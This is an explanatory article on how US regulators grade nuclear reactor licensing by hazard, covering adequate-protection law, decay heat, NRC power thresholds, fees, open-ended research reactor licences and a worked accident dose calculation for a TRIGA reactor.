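# Graded licensing of nuclear reactors, from research reactors to microreactors

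## What a reactor licence must show, and why hazards differ

Graded licensing matches a nuclear regulator's requirements for a reactor to the harm the reactor could do. A reactor splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, in a controlled chain reaction. Each split releases heat and radiation and leaves lighter atoms, called fission products, most of which are radioactive. Power stations use the heat, while research reactors are run for the radiation, which scientists use to study materials, train people and make medical isotopes. Most research reactors in the United States are at universities and colleges.

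The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, oversees 31 operating research and test reactors. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*, their heat output ranges from 0.10 watt to 20 megawatts (MW), compared with about 3,000 MW for a typical power reactor. Several companies also plan microreactors, which are small commercial reactors with outputs from kilowatts to tens of megawatts, and in May 2026 the NRC proposed a separate rule for them, 10 CFR Part 57. All of these reactors need a licence, but some take much more work to license than others.

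### The burden of proof

A reactor licence is the state's permission to build or run a particular reactor on stated terms. The U.S. Code's *License required* section prohibits anyone from manufacturing, possessing or using a "utilization facility", the legal category that covers reactors, without a licence from the Commission. The would-be operator therefore has to make the case for safety, and the regulator can refuse a licence without proving that the reactor is dangerous.

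The U.S. Code's *License applications* section lists what goes into that case: the amount, kind and source of the nuclear material, the place of use, the characteristics of the facility, and anything else the Commission needs in order to find that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Code also allows the Commission to revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application.

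Adequate protection is the safety standard for every licensed reactor, and Congress never defined it numerically. William Ostendorff, then an NRC commissioner, concluded from the statute and court cases that the Commission has wide discretion in deciding whether a reactor meets the standard. His account, reprinted by the American Nuclear Society, adds that the Commission may decide case by case, must consider only radiological hazards, and need not aim for zero risk. In a case that reached the D.C. Circuit (1975), the regulator had disclaimed absolute assurance and relied on "reasonable assurance" instead. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) describes the combined standard, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", as the basis of all NRC reactor licensing.

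The NRC may weigh costs when it considers improvements beyond adequate protection, but not when it decides what adequate protection is. In 1987 the same court struck down an NRC rule on changes to plants that already held licences because, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the rule improperly let the agency consider economic costs.

The central document in an application is the safety analysis report. It describes the design and the site, analyses hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent them or limit their effects. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes how an application for a power station is reviewed. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. They then examine the site, the design, the plant's response to accidents, its routine discharges and the emergency plans,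 and publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert body, also gives advice, and the public can take part in hearings.

In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Applicants still bear the burden of proof. Another new rule lets them reuse test data from military and Department of Energy demonstration reactors, but they must show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazard that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026).

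### Building first, operating later

The traditional route has two steps. The applicant first submits a preliminary safety analysis report to apply for a construction permit, which allows building but not operation. During construction the applicant completes the design, then applies for an operating licence with a final report and a set of technical specifications, the limits within which the reactor must run. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, is at the first step with a 300 MW (electric) reactor at Clinch River. NRC staff have recommended a construction permit for it, according to a July 2026 item carried with the American Nuclear Society's *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*. Since 1989 applicants have also been able to choose a combined licence, which covers both steps but still requires the NRC to verify specified inspections and tests before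 the plant starts up.

The first contested licensing case under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 concerned how much a regulator must know before allowing construction. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a relatively new type, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, granted a provisional construction permit, although its own advisory committee had been noncommittal at best about whether the reactor would be safe to run. Three labour unions objected, arguing that the Commission had to be as sure about safe operation before construction as it would have to be before start-up.

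In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. To issue a construction permit, the Commission needed only enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. It could wait for the final design before making a positive finding of adequate protection. The justices reasoned that reactor technology was moving fast and that engineers might solve some problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and the Commission could give no weight to the money already spent when deciding whether to allow operation.

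Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe it would work that way. Once millions had been invested in a plant, he wrote, the momentum would be on the applicant's side, and no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". Senator Hubert Humphrey had voiced the same fear when the Senate debated the bill. The majority pointed to the remaining safeguards: a public report from the advisory committee, a hearing if the unions wanted one, court review, and a staged rise to full power with a public hearing at each stage. It would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers. These legal safeguards only partly answer Douglas's prediction about how officials would act under pressure.

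### How regulators measure harm

The main harm that a safety analysis tries to predict is radiation dose. American rules express dose in rem (1 rem is 10 millisieverts in international units). A chest X-ray gives roughly 0.01 rem. Natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays give the average American about 0.3 rem a year, and medical procedures add about the same amount. One CT scan of the abdomen gives about 1 rem. A dose of several hundred rem over a short time can kill.

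Dose limits usually refer to the total effective dose equivalent (TEDE), which is the dose from radiation sources outside the body plus the dose from radioactive material breathed in or swallowed.

### What makes one reactor more dangerous than another

The first thing to know about a reactor is how much radioactive material it holds, which depends on its power and running time. Based on the constants in Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, a reactor consumes 1.2 to 1.3 grams of uranium-235 per megawatt-day of heat, and most of that mass turns into fission products. A year at full power therefore uses up about 2 milligrams in a 5-watt teaching reactor and around 1.4 tonnes in a 3,000 MW power reactor. The figure for the larger reactor is only indicative, because plutonium bred in the fuel supplies part of its energy.

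Fission products do little harm while they stay inside the fuel and its metal cladding, but stored energy can drive them out. Water under high pressure can flash to steam, and some coolants and other materials can burn. Many research reactors avoid the pressure problem because their cores sit at the bottom of an open pool, under about 20 feet of water that cools the fuel and shields the people above. The Lake Erie reactor, by contrast, had a steel shell around it that could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, larger than any expert in the case thought at all likely.

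The chain reaction itself can also supply the energy, if power climbs faster than the fuel can shed heat. Engineers therefore ask how much reactivity a mistake or failure could add, and how quickly. Reactivity is a measure of how far the chain reaction is from holding steady. According to the NRC, every research and test reactor it licenses has a built-in feature that cuts power before it reaches an unacceptable level. One common fuel, TRIGA, contains hydrogen, which slows neutrons and so sustains the reaction. When the fuel heats up, so does the hydrogen, and the reaction weakens almost at once. This part of the hazard depends far more on core design than on rated power.

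The hazard also depends on how far people are from the reactor, because a release thins out as it travels and people farther away have more time to take shelter or leave. The emergency planning zone is the area for which the operator plans protective actions in advance. Around a research reactor it often ends at the wall of the reactor room, whereas the operator of a power station has to plan for people well outside the fence.

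### Decay heat, worked through

Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, so a 1,000 MW reactor still produces about 70 MW. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel can fail and release fission products.

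A short formula, usually credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives the decline over time:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, T is how long the reactor ran before shutdown and t is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. For a reactor that ran for a year (T ≈ 31.6 million seconds) and stopped an hour ago (t = 3,600 seconds), the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying their difference by 0.0622 gives 0.010, so decay heat an hour after shutdown is about 1% of operating power.

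| Reactor (thermal power) | Decay heat after 1 hour | Decay heat after 1 day | Cooling needed after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 W, teaching | 0.05 W | 0.02 W | None |
| 1 MW, university | 10 kW | 4.4 kW | Still water; air is normally enough if the water is lost |
| 20 MW, large test reactor | 200 kW | 89 kW | Heat removal for a time; possibly emergency cooling if the water is lost |
| 3,000 MW, power station | 30 MW | 13 MW | Dependable heat removal long after shutdown |

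Ten kilowatts, the output of about four electric kettles, would take more than two hours to warm a pool of 20 tonnes of water by one degree Celsius. Thirty megawatts boils away about 13 kilograms of water every second, so a power reactor needs either active cooling, with pumps and a supply of electricity, or a passive system that does the same job.

The NRC's own dividing line for research reactors is 2 MW. Adams explains in *The Application of a Graded Approach*, an account from inside the agency, that the line is there because at about that power, depending on the design, air alone may no longer cool the fuel enough after a complete loss of coolant, and the reactor could need an emergency cooling system.

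The table assumes a full year of continuous operation, so it overstates the decay heat of the many university reactors that run on a limited schedule. One hour after shutdown, the 1 MW reactor gives off about 4 kW if it has run for a single eight-hour day at full power, instead of the 10 kW in the table. Argonne National Laboratory expects the formula itself to overstate the heat by a factor of two or less, and considers this kind of estimate most useful for the first few days after shutdown. Argonne also questions the formula's origin, since neither of the papers usually cited for it appears to contain it. None of this changes the comparison between reactors whose decay heat differs by a factor of 600 million.

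### What a regulator can grade

Because reactor hazards differ so much, regulators use a graded approach, scaling the depth of analysis, the requirements and the oversight to the hazard of each facility. Treating a teaching laboratory like a power station would add a great deal of paperwork for almost no gain in safety. Regulators often group reactors into tiers, each with its own obligations. People who argue about tiers don't always mean the same thing by "lighter" regulation, which can refer to the safety standard, the evidence or the oversight.

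American law requires adequate protection in every tier, so regulators cannot lower the safety standard for small reactors and leave people nearby less protected. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements*, published in 2023, similarly applies every safety requirement to every type of research reactor, without waivers, and grades only how an operator complies. A small reactor often needs less equipment to reach the same level of protection. If its fuel cannot overheat in air, for example, it can omit an emergency cooling system without making the neighbours less safe. Numerical limits can even be stricter for small reactors. When Adams wrote, around 2015, the permitted public dose from a research reactor's main siting accident was well below the figure for power reactors, and operators had more freedom over where to build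 in exchange.

A regulator can keep the same standard but accept less evidence that a reactor meets it. For example, when an operator applies to renew the licence of a reactor below 2 MW without a power increase, NRC reviewers concentrate on the design and operation, the accident analysis, radiation protection and the technical specifications. This saves work for the operator and the regulator, but the regulator knows less about the small reactor than about a large one, and relies on the low hazard to limit the harm from any problem in the parts nobody examined.

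Once a research or test reactor is running, NRC inspectors normally complete their programme in one year if its power is 2 MW or more, with two weeks on site. Below 2 MW, they take two years and spend one week on site in each. When inspectors visit less often, a badly run reactor can drift from its licence conditions for longer, even if the original analysis was good.

Graded licensing depends on putting the reactor in the right tier, but someone has to choose the tier before the full analysis that would justify it has been done. The first step of the IAEA method is to rate a research reactor as high hazard if a radiological hazard could extend beyond the site, medium if it could extend beyond the reactor hall and its connected experimental areas but not off the site, and low if it could reach no further than those areas. The second step is to decide how deeply to analyse each safety requirement.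 But working out how far a release could reach, as the first step requires, itself takes accident analysis. Some of the factors the IAEA lists for the first step, such as power and fuel enrichment, appear on a data sheet. Others have to be calculated, including the source term (the amount, form and timing of the radioactive material that escapes from the fuel), and expert judgement is used where the analysis is not yet available.

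Thermal power is the usual proxy for a reactor's hazard. It works well within a familiar family of reactors, where the radioactive inventory and decay heat rise with power. It is a much poorer guide to stored energy or sudden power surges, and new fuels and coolants further weaken the link between power and hazard. The IAEA guide is meant mainly for conventional research reactors of up to several tens of megawatts, with a caution that fast reactors and other specialised designs may need more guidance.

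The Lake Erie permit also rested on incomplete knowledge, but the Commission had to finish the analysis before the reactor could start. By contrast, a reactor in a light tier may never get the full study, so one placed too low can run for decades without the work that would have exposed the mistake. To address this, regulators may assume an accident worse than any credible one and check that its consequences are tolerable, or, as in the proposed Part 57, require a design to pass a test before it can use the lighter route. Both methods require someone to choose the right accident or test while much about the design is still unknown.

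## The lighter American regime for research reactors

The Atomic Energy Act classifies American reactors by purpose before power. Section 103 covers commercial and industrial facilities, section 104a covers medical therapy, and section 104c covers research and development. Under section 104c, as Adams quotes it, the NRC must impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as it finds will let it protect public health and safety, promote the common defence and security, and permit widespread and diverse research. Section 104a contains a similar instruction for medical facilities, as the NRC explains in *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024), which sets out new rules for both groups.

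The instruction protects research from the cost of regulation. A low-power university reactor may have a single part-time employee, and even a more powerful one may have only four or five full-time staff, who usually handle licensing on top of their other work. A requirement that adds one full-time engineer is a minor expense for a power company but could close a small teaching reactor. However, the Act defines research and development broadly, from theoretical analysis to the experimental production and testing of devices, materials and processes for demonstration. A company trying out a new reactor may therefore also qualify.

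According to the NRC staff slides *The Application of Minimum Regulation to Research and Test Reactors* (2017), public health and safety is paramount, and the minimum level of regulation becomes stricter as a reactor's risk rises. The statute does not define the minimum and leaves it to the Commission to determine, so an operator who thinks a requirement excessive has little in the text to rely on. The instruction has influenced the agency's own rule-making, and the NRC cited it in 2024 when it ended fixed licence terms for most research reactors.

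### How much a research reactor may sell

A research reactor can earn money, but the NRC treats it as a commercial facility if too much of its spending goes to commercial work. When Adams wrote, around 2015, the limit was 50% of the annual cost of owning and running the reactor. Commercial work meant making materials, products or energy for sale, or selling services other than research, development, education and training.

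Congress loosened this test in January 2019, in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act. A section 104c licensee may now recover up to 75% of its annual costs by selling energy and services, as long as energy sales cover no more than 50% of those costs. Income from research, development, education and training doesn't count towards either limit. A reactor that costs $4 million a year to own and run could bring in $3 million from commercial irradiation work, or $2 million from electricity and $1 million from irradiation. The change mostly helps companies that want to test a new design and sell some of its output.

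An owner who exceeds the limit needs a section 103 licence, which requires review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and a hearing before construction. Adams justifies the stricter process partly by saying that commercial research reactors carry a higher risk, but a physical basis for this is hard to see. A commercial owner may run the reactor for more hours and build up more fission products, yet safety analyses for research reactors already allow for long operation at the maximum licensed power. The purpose of section 104c better explains the distinction, since Congress asked for minimum regulation to help research, and that reason does not extend to a business.

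### The power thresholds

From 1958 until January 2025, American rules separated research reactors from testing facilities mainly by thermal power, with a threshold of 10 MW. Adams thinks the figure is related to the radiation dose that would result if a significant amount of fuel failed. At full power for a year, a 10 MW reactor uses up about 4.6 kilograms of uranium-235, most of which turns into fission products. Only one operating reactor was above the threshold, a 20 MW reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory in Maryland. The University of Missouri's reactor in Columbia, at exactly 10 MW, counted as a research reactor.

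A reactor with certain design features was classed as a testing facility above just 1 MW. Liquid fuel was one such feature because it readily releases gaseous fission products during normal operation, while solid fuel holds them in. A liquid-fuelled reactor therefore needs extra equipment to contain the gas. The rule also covered reactors with a circulating loop through the core for testing fuel. Such a loop is complicated, and the experimental fuel inside it may be more likely to release fission products than the small samples in other experiments.

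The remaining feature was an experimental space in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches, or about 100 square centimetres. Adams describes the danger as a large water hole. If someone drops a fuel element or graphite block into it while the reactor is running, power can surge and the fuel cladding can fail. The limit may come from the size of those objects, since graphite blocks in research reactors are 4 inches square, or 16 square inches, and a common type of fuel element is 3 inches square.

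These explanations are reconstructions, because Adams found no clear reason for the 10 MW and 1 MW figures in the historical record, and the NRC acknowledged in 2024 that the technical basis of both is "not explicitly documented". It makes sense to treat the three design features as hazards, but neither account explains why their threshold was 1 MW rather than 500 kW or 2 MW.

The 2 MW threshold has a firmer basis, because air cooling may stop being enough at roughly that power. Reactors above the threshold can also make the samples placed in them highly radioactive, and reviewers have to account for that material. NRC staff also consider sabotage for reactors of 2 MW or more.

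Of the 30 operating non-power facilities outside the testing class, only two need an emergency core cooling system according to their safety analyses, those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Davis. Even within this group, power alone doesn't determine the need. The Davis reactor is rated at 2.3 MW, while Missouri's reactor needs no such system at more than four times that power. The two systems only have to pour water into the top of the tank or pool for a limited time after shutdown, until the decay heat falls far enough for air to carry it away.

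Emergency planning uses finer bands, divided at 100 W, 100 kW and 2 MW. The stock of fission products grows with power, and no new physical effect begins at 100 W or 100 kW. A year at full power uses up about 46 milligrams of uranium-235 at 100 W, 46 grams at 100 kW and 0.9 kilograms at 2 MW. A reactor above 2 MW needs an emergency organisation that can work around the clock for a long period, but a 100 W reactor does not. Of the 31 reactors that Adams lists, four are in the lowest band, one (Purdue University's 1 kW reactor) is in the second, 22 are between 100 kW and 2 MW, and four are in the highest.

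The emergency planning guide and the inspection programme both divide reactors at 2 MW, but the guide puts a reactor of exactly 2 MW in the lower band, while the programme puts it in the upper group. Adams lists one such reactor, which belongs to the Rhode Island Atomic Energy Commission. It therefore gets the closer inspections but has the lighter emergency planning requirements.

### What changes between the classes

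The table combines Adams's account with later rule changes, but the fees and penalties are from about 2015 and are useful mainly for comparing the classes.

| Requirement | Research reactor (non-commercial) | Testing facility | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design criteria | No general criteria; the design must keep doses acceptable | As for a research reactor | General Design Criteria for water-cooled plants |
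| Advisory committee review | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory hearing | No | Before construction | Before construction |
| Environmental review | Environmental assessment | Normally a full environmental impact statement | Normally a full environmental impact statement |
| Siting | Guidance only | Siting regulations (10 CFR Part 100) | Siting regulations (10 CFR Part 100) |
| Licence term | No end date | Up to 40 years, renewable | Up to 40 years, renewable |
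| Emergency plan | Depends on power band; NRC decides the size of the zone case by case | As for a research reactor | Covers people well outside the site |
| Security | Depends on type and amount of nuclear material; sabotage considered from 2 MW | As for a research reactor | Protection against sabotage at every plant |
| Inspection | One week on site a year below 2 MW; two weeks at 2 MW or more | Two weeks on site a year at 2 MW or more | Resident inspectors |
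| Insurance | $1 million to $2.5 million, depending on power | Separate formula | $500 million per site, plus a share in an industry pool |
| Annual fee (2015) | $83,500 unless exempt | $83,500 unless exempt | $5.03 million |
| Base civil penalty (about 2015) | $7,000 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

Licensing a reactor as a testing facility instead of a research reactor changes the procedure far more than the engineering rules. The applicant faces an outside expert committee, a hearing, a longer environmental review and formal siting regulations, but still doesn't have to meet the General Design Criteria. Those criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled power plants, and many would make little sense for a reactor with an open pool or a solid block of fuel. A non-power reactor mainly has to keep radiation doses to staff and the public within acceptable limits, in normal operation and in accidents,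 and its designer can choose how to do that.

An application for a research reactor covers nearly as many subjects as one for a power reactor. The NRC's *Guidelines for Preparing and Reviewing Applications for the Licensing of Non-Power Reactors* (1996) has 18 chapters, covering topics from earthquakes and electrical power to waste and decommissioning. Applicants don't have to follow its format and may use other methods that achieve the same result. The reviewer's work depends on the design. A core that cools itself by natural circulation takes less analysis than one that needs pumps, and a larger stock of fission products may require a containment building and other safety equipment.

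Operator licensing is also demanding. The NRC's *Non-Power Facilities* describes a comprehensive written examination and a hands-on operating test for each new reactor operator. A licence lasts six years, and operators retrain on a two-year cycle and take an operating test every year. Training matters even at a small reactor, because a mistake with a control rod or an experiment can still cause a power surge.

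The NRC bases security rules for research and test reactors mainly on the type and amount of nuclear material and on whether the fuel is so radioactive that it would be dangerous to steal. Its rules on protecting digital equipment do not apply to these reactors. The minimum level of security has risen over time, though. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC put these reactors on heightened alert, and between 2002 and 2004 it obtained commitments from the operators that held nuclear fuel to take extra measures against theft and sabotage.

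#### Procedures that are becoming lighter for everyone

Some differences between the classes are shrinking because the NRC is relaxing the rules for larger reactors. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a construction permit for a testing facility or a commercial reactor even if nobody objects, as the NRC (2026) explained in an April rule. In the past, according to the NRC, these hearings often came near the end of a review, after the agency had finished much of the technical work. The rule removed hearing requirements that the Act doesn't impose, and a June policy allows an informal meeting format.

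Kairos Power's Hermes 2 test reactor had its mandatory hearing under an earlier, 2024 revision of the process, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). A bill in Congress would abolish uncontested hearings, Exchange Monitor (2026) reported. Opponents of a licence would keep the right to seek a contested hearing under the NRC's policy. If the bill passes, testing facilities and research reactors will have the same hearing rules.

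The advisory committee's role may also shrink. The NRC's November 2026 rule on the committee takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments, according to Newsroom America, so it can't apply before late January 2027. The committee might then give a testing facility with a familiar design much less attention than a novel one.

More of the table could change soon after that. As of 1 September 2026, the NRC planned to publish final rules on security in January 2027 and on environmental review and reactor siting in February, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Executive Order 14300, issued in 2025, directed the NRC to speed up licensing. The NRC describes its proposal on power plant licensing as its most comprehensive update in decades.

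#### Insurance, fees and penalties

The insurance requirement for research reactors rises in steps with power. Licensees that have to carry insurance need $1 million of cover for reactors up to 10 kW, $1.5 million for those above 10 kW and up to 1 MW, and $2.5 million for those above 1 MW and up to 10 MW. A 10 MW reactor therefore needs only 2.5 times as much cover as a 10 kW reactor, although it has 1,000 times the power.

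Fees are even less proportional to power. In 2015 the fee for a power reactor was about 60 times the fee for a research reactor, but per megawatt, a 1 MW research reactor subject to the fee was charged about 50 times as much as a 3,000 MW power reactor. Small operators would find such fees hard to afford, but federally and state-owned research reactors are exempt. The NRC has since revised its fee schedule, most recently effective 17 August 2026.

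### Licences without an end date

The NRC made its largest recent change to research reactor licensing in a rule published on 30 December 2024 (89 FR 106234). Until then, a research reactor licence had a fixed term of at most 40 years, and a renewal usually added 20. Since 29 January 2025, new licences for research reactors and medical facilities have had no end date. Testing facilities and commercial non-power facilities still get fixed terms of up to 40 years.

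In 2008, the Commission had asked its staff to improve the renewal process, partly because of a backlog of applications. The NRC proposed the rule in March 2017, and the staff sent a final draft to the commissioners in June 2019. They approved it in September 2024, according to the NRC.

The case for dropping the end date is that these reactors pose little hazard and change slowly. They run at low temperature and pressure, and NRC reviewers found no significant ageing problems during licence renewals. The two parts most likely to need watching are the fuel cladding and the instruments. Operators inspect the fuel periodically, and monitoring quickly detects leaks. If an instrument fails, the reactor shuts down automatically. All the licensees together request only about five licence amendments a year, and each facility formally evaluates about five changes a year that need no prior approval.

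Renewal had also been the only time an operator had to submit an updated safety analysis report. Twenty years or more could pass between reports, and by then the people who knew the reactor's history had often left. In the latest round of renewals, the NRC found that some reports did not adequately describe the basis for the reactor's license. Reviewers had to ask for the missing information, which slowed the process.

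The new rule requires every non-power facility, including testing facilities, to update its report at least every five years. Each update must cover changes up to six months before the filing date. An order listed in Justia's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission February 12, 2025* (2025) modified existing licences and set the first due dates. The NRC planned to stagger these dates over five years, starting with reactors that had recently renewed their licences, because their reports should need the least work.

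Updates every five years keep records accurate better than a large renewal exercise every two decades. But they are a weaker substitute for renewal's other purpose, which was to let the NRC and the public reconsider the whole basis of the licence. Under a fixed term, an operator who wanted to continue had to make the case for safety again, whereas an open-ended licence continues unless the NRC finds a reason to modify, suspend or revoke it. The public can read the updates and petition the NRC to act, but can no longer request a hearing in a renewal proceeding.

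Even before the new rule, an operator who applied for renewal in time could keep running past the licence's end date while the NRC reviewed the application. The new rule also requires one detailed review before a reactor's licence becomes open-ended, so a reactor that has not been renewed under the 1996 guidelines must go through renewal one more time. When NRC staff first outlined open-ended licences in 2008, they suggested report updates about every two years and extra inspections of maintenance and design changes, but the final rule allows five years between updates and relies on the existing inspection programme.

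The NRC estimated that the whole rule would save the average facility a modest $78,000 to $166,000 over 20 years, or roughly $4,000 to $8,000 a year. The agency would save $12 million over the same period, more than twice the total for all the facilities. Part of the saving comes from dropping the financial information that operators used to submit at renewal. The NRC had found that this information contributed little to the safety decision.

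Testing facilities and commercial non-power facilities must now file a sufficient renewal application at least two years before their licence expires if they want to keep operating past that date. The old deadline was 30 days, which left the NRC too little time to find out whether an application was complete.

### Replacing the 10 MW line

The same rule removed power level from the definition of a testing facility. A non-power reactor is now a testing facility if its analysed accident doses exceed the criterion for research reactors, or if the Commission decides that its design, operation or use and the associated risk warrant that classification.

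The National Institute of Standards and Technology had called the 10 MW threshold arbitrary in its comments on the 2017 proposal and asked for a definition based on risk. The institute had an interest in the outcome because it runs the only operating testing facility, but its argument was sound, and the NRC accepted it. A power limit does not reflect a reactor's safety equipment or the barriers that must fail before radioactive material can escape. Under the new definition, a reactor above 10 MW can qualify as a research reactor if its design keeps accident doses low enough, and a smaller one with weak barriers can be classified as a testing facility.

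The definition also no longer includes liquid fuel, test loops or large openings in the core. The Commission can still consider them when it uses its discretion. This lets it catch hazards that the dose analysis misses, but makes the outcome harder for applicants to predict.

The fee rules still use the old definition because Congress defined research reactors in the 1990 law behind the exemption from annual fees, and the NRC concluded that it could not change that definition on its own. A federally owned reactor above 10 MW could therefore count as a research reactor for safety purposes but not qualify for that exemption.

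The dose-based definition fits the hazard better but is harder to apply, because an applicant has to complete the accident analysis before it knows whether it will face a mandatory hearing and the Part 100 siting rules. If a reactor is close to the limit, its class can depend on the choice of accident and the assumptions about how much material escapes.

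## Bounding the worst accident instead of analysing every one

Operators of research reactors usually assume a release of fission products worse than any they consider credible, called the maximum hypothetical accident (MHA), and calculate the dose it would give someone outside the fence. If that dose is tolerable, they don't have to estimate how often smaller releases might happen or calculate the dose from each one.

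The operator still has to consider other accidents. The NRC's 1996 guidelines list eight kinds alongside the MHA: a sudden addition of reactivity, loss of coolant, loss of coolant flow, mishandled or faulty fuel, a failed experiment, loss of electrical power, external events, and mishandled or faulty equipment. The MHA can stand in for these only if its consequences are worse, so choosing the right accident matters at least as much as calculating its consequences.

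### Choosing the accident

According to Adams, NRC staff usually apply a standard MHA for each type of reactor and grade it. Many research reactors use plate fuel, thin sheets of uranium-bearing material inside metal cladding. If such a reactor has too little power to melt its fuel, the MHA is the loss of cladding from a specified fraction of the plates. At higher power, the MHA is the melting of a specified fraction of the plates, which lets more fission products escape.

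The University of California, Davis, runs a TRIGA reactor at the McClellan Nuclear Research Center (MNRC) in Sacramento. TRIGA fuel comes in rods called elements. According to MNRC's *Radiological Impact of Accidents* (2022), the accepted MHA for a TRIGA reactor is a split in the cladding of one element, in air, before the fission products have had any time to decay.

An operator can use a milder MHA only after showing that the fuel cannot melt. If that finding is wrong, the operator will bound the wrong accident, and the dose calculation will not reveal the mistake.

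### From the fuel to the fence

The calculation follows radioactive material from the fuel to a person's body. The analyst starts with the inventory, which is the amount of each radioactive substance, or nuclide, in the core, and takes the share that is in the damaged fuel. Only part of that share escapes from the fuel, and water and the building hold some of it back. The wind dilutes the rest. Someone downwind breathes in a little of the contaminated air, and a dose coefficient converts the inhaled amount into rem. The analyst multiplies these factors for each nuclide and adds up the results:

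Dose = Σ (A × w × χ/Q × B × C)

- A is the inventory of the nuclide in the damaged fuel, in curies. One curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.
- w is the fraction that reaches the outside air.
- χ/Q is the dispersion factor, which gives the concentration at the person's position, added up over time, for each curie released.
- B is the breathing rate.
- C is the dose coefficient, in rem per curie inhaled.

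For example, the 2022 analysis of the Davis reactor covers operation at 1 MW, although Adams listed the reactor at 2.3 MW. MNRC assumed that the cladding failed on the fuel element with the highest power, which produces 17.69 kW, or about 1.8% of the reactor's total. The table shows iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and gives the largest inhaled dose of any nuclide in this accident.

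| Step | Factor | Result for iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the damaged element | | 611 curies |
| Escape from the fuel into the gap under the cladding | 0.0000236 | 0.0144 curies |
| Escape from the gap into the reactor room | 0.5 | 0.0072 curies |
| Escape from the building | 0.5 | 0.0036 curies |
| Dispersion to a point 66 metres away | 0.0052 s/m³ | 0.000019 curie-seconds per m³ |
| Breathing | 0.00033 m³/s | 6.2 billionths of a curie inhaled |
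| Conversion to dose | 33,000 rem per curie | 0.0002 rem |

MNRC calculated the spread of the plume with HotSpot, a program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The dispersion factor in the table follows from the standard plume formula and MNRC's values for the plume's width and height, with a wind of 1 metre per second and a release 19 feet above the ground. The dose coefficient is the standard federal value for iodine-131.

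The other isotopes of iodine add about 0.0001 rem of inhaled dose. The noble gases krypton and xenon mostly irradiate people from outside the body as the cloud passes, so the analyst uses an external dose coefficient for them and no breathing rate. MNRC calculated that the highest total dose outside the fence was 0.56 millirem (thousandths of a rem), about what the average American receives from natural sources in 16 hours.

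Staff inside the building would receive far more. A worker who took five minutes to leave the reactor room would get about 300 millirem, and one who left within two minutes would get 120. Both doses are well below the annual limit for workers of 5,000 millirem (5 rem). But this kind of dose calculation doesn't cover every danger to staff. In 1961, for example, an explosion at SL-1, a small US Army reactor, killed three operators.

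#### Where the margin comes from

Most of the inputs raise the calculated dose. MNRC assumed a year of continuous running at full power, or 8,760 megawatt-hours, but thinks the reactor is unlikely to exceed 2,000 in any year. Operators move fuel only when the reactor is shut down, and MNRC struggled to find a credible way for a freshly used element to split in air. If the element split under water instead, the analysts expect the pool would hold back 95% of the iodine that left the gap.

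The factor of 0.5 for iodine escaping from the gap is also high. It comes from a 1962 method for siting power and test reactors. Experiments and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station suggest that the true factor could be as low as 0.006.

The first release fraction is the most important input because more than 99.99% of the iodine, krypton and xenon stays in the fuel, and no other step reduces the dose nearly as much. The fraction depends on how hot the fuel gets. MNRC used 400°C, although measurements from an instrumented element indicated that the hottest fuel was closer to 330°C.

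Even here, a release fraction 1,000 times higher would raise the dose to 0.56 rem, still below the present criterion of 1 rem. At the original release fraction, if the cladding failed on every element in the core instead of one, the dose would be about 57 times higher, or 0.03 rem. A more refined analysis of airborne releases would therefore take extra work and lead to the same decision.

### How much dose is tolerable

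The dose that an applicant may calculate depends on the class of reactor, and for research reactors it has changed twice.

| Reactor | Period | Accident dose criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Before 1994 | 0.5 rem to the whole body, 3 rem to the thyroid |
| Research reactor | 1994 to January 2025 | 0.1 rem TEDE |
| Research reactor | Since 29 January 2025 | 1 rem TEDE |
| Microreactor under Part 57 | Proposed in 2026 | 1 rem TEDE |
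| Testing facility | Current | 25 rem to the whole body, 300 rem to the thyroid |
| Power reactor | Current | 25 rem |

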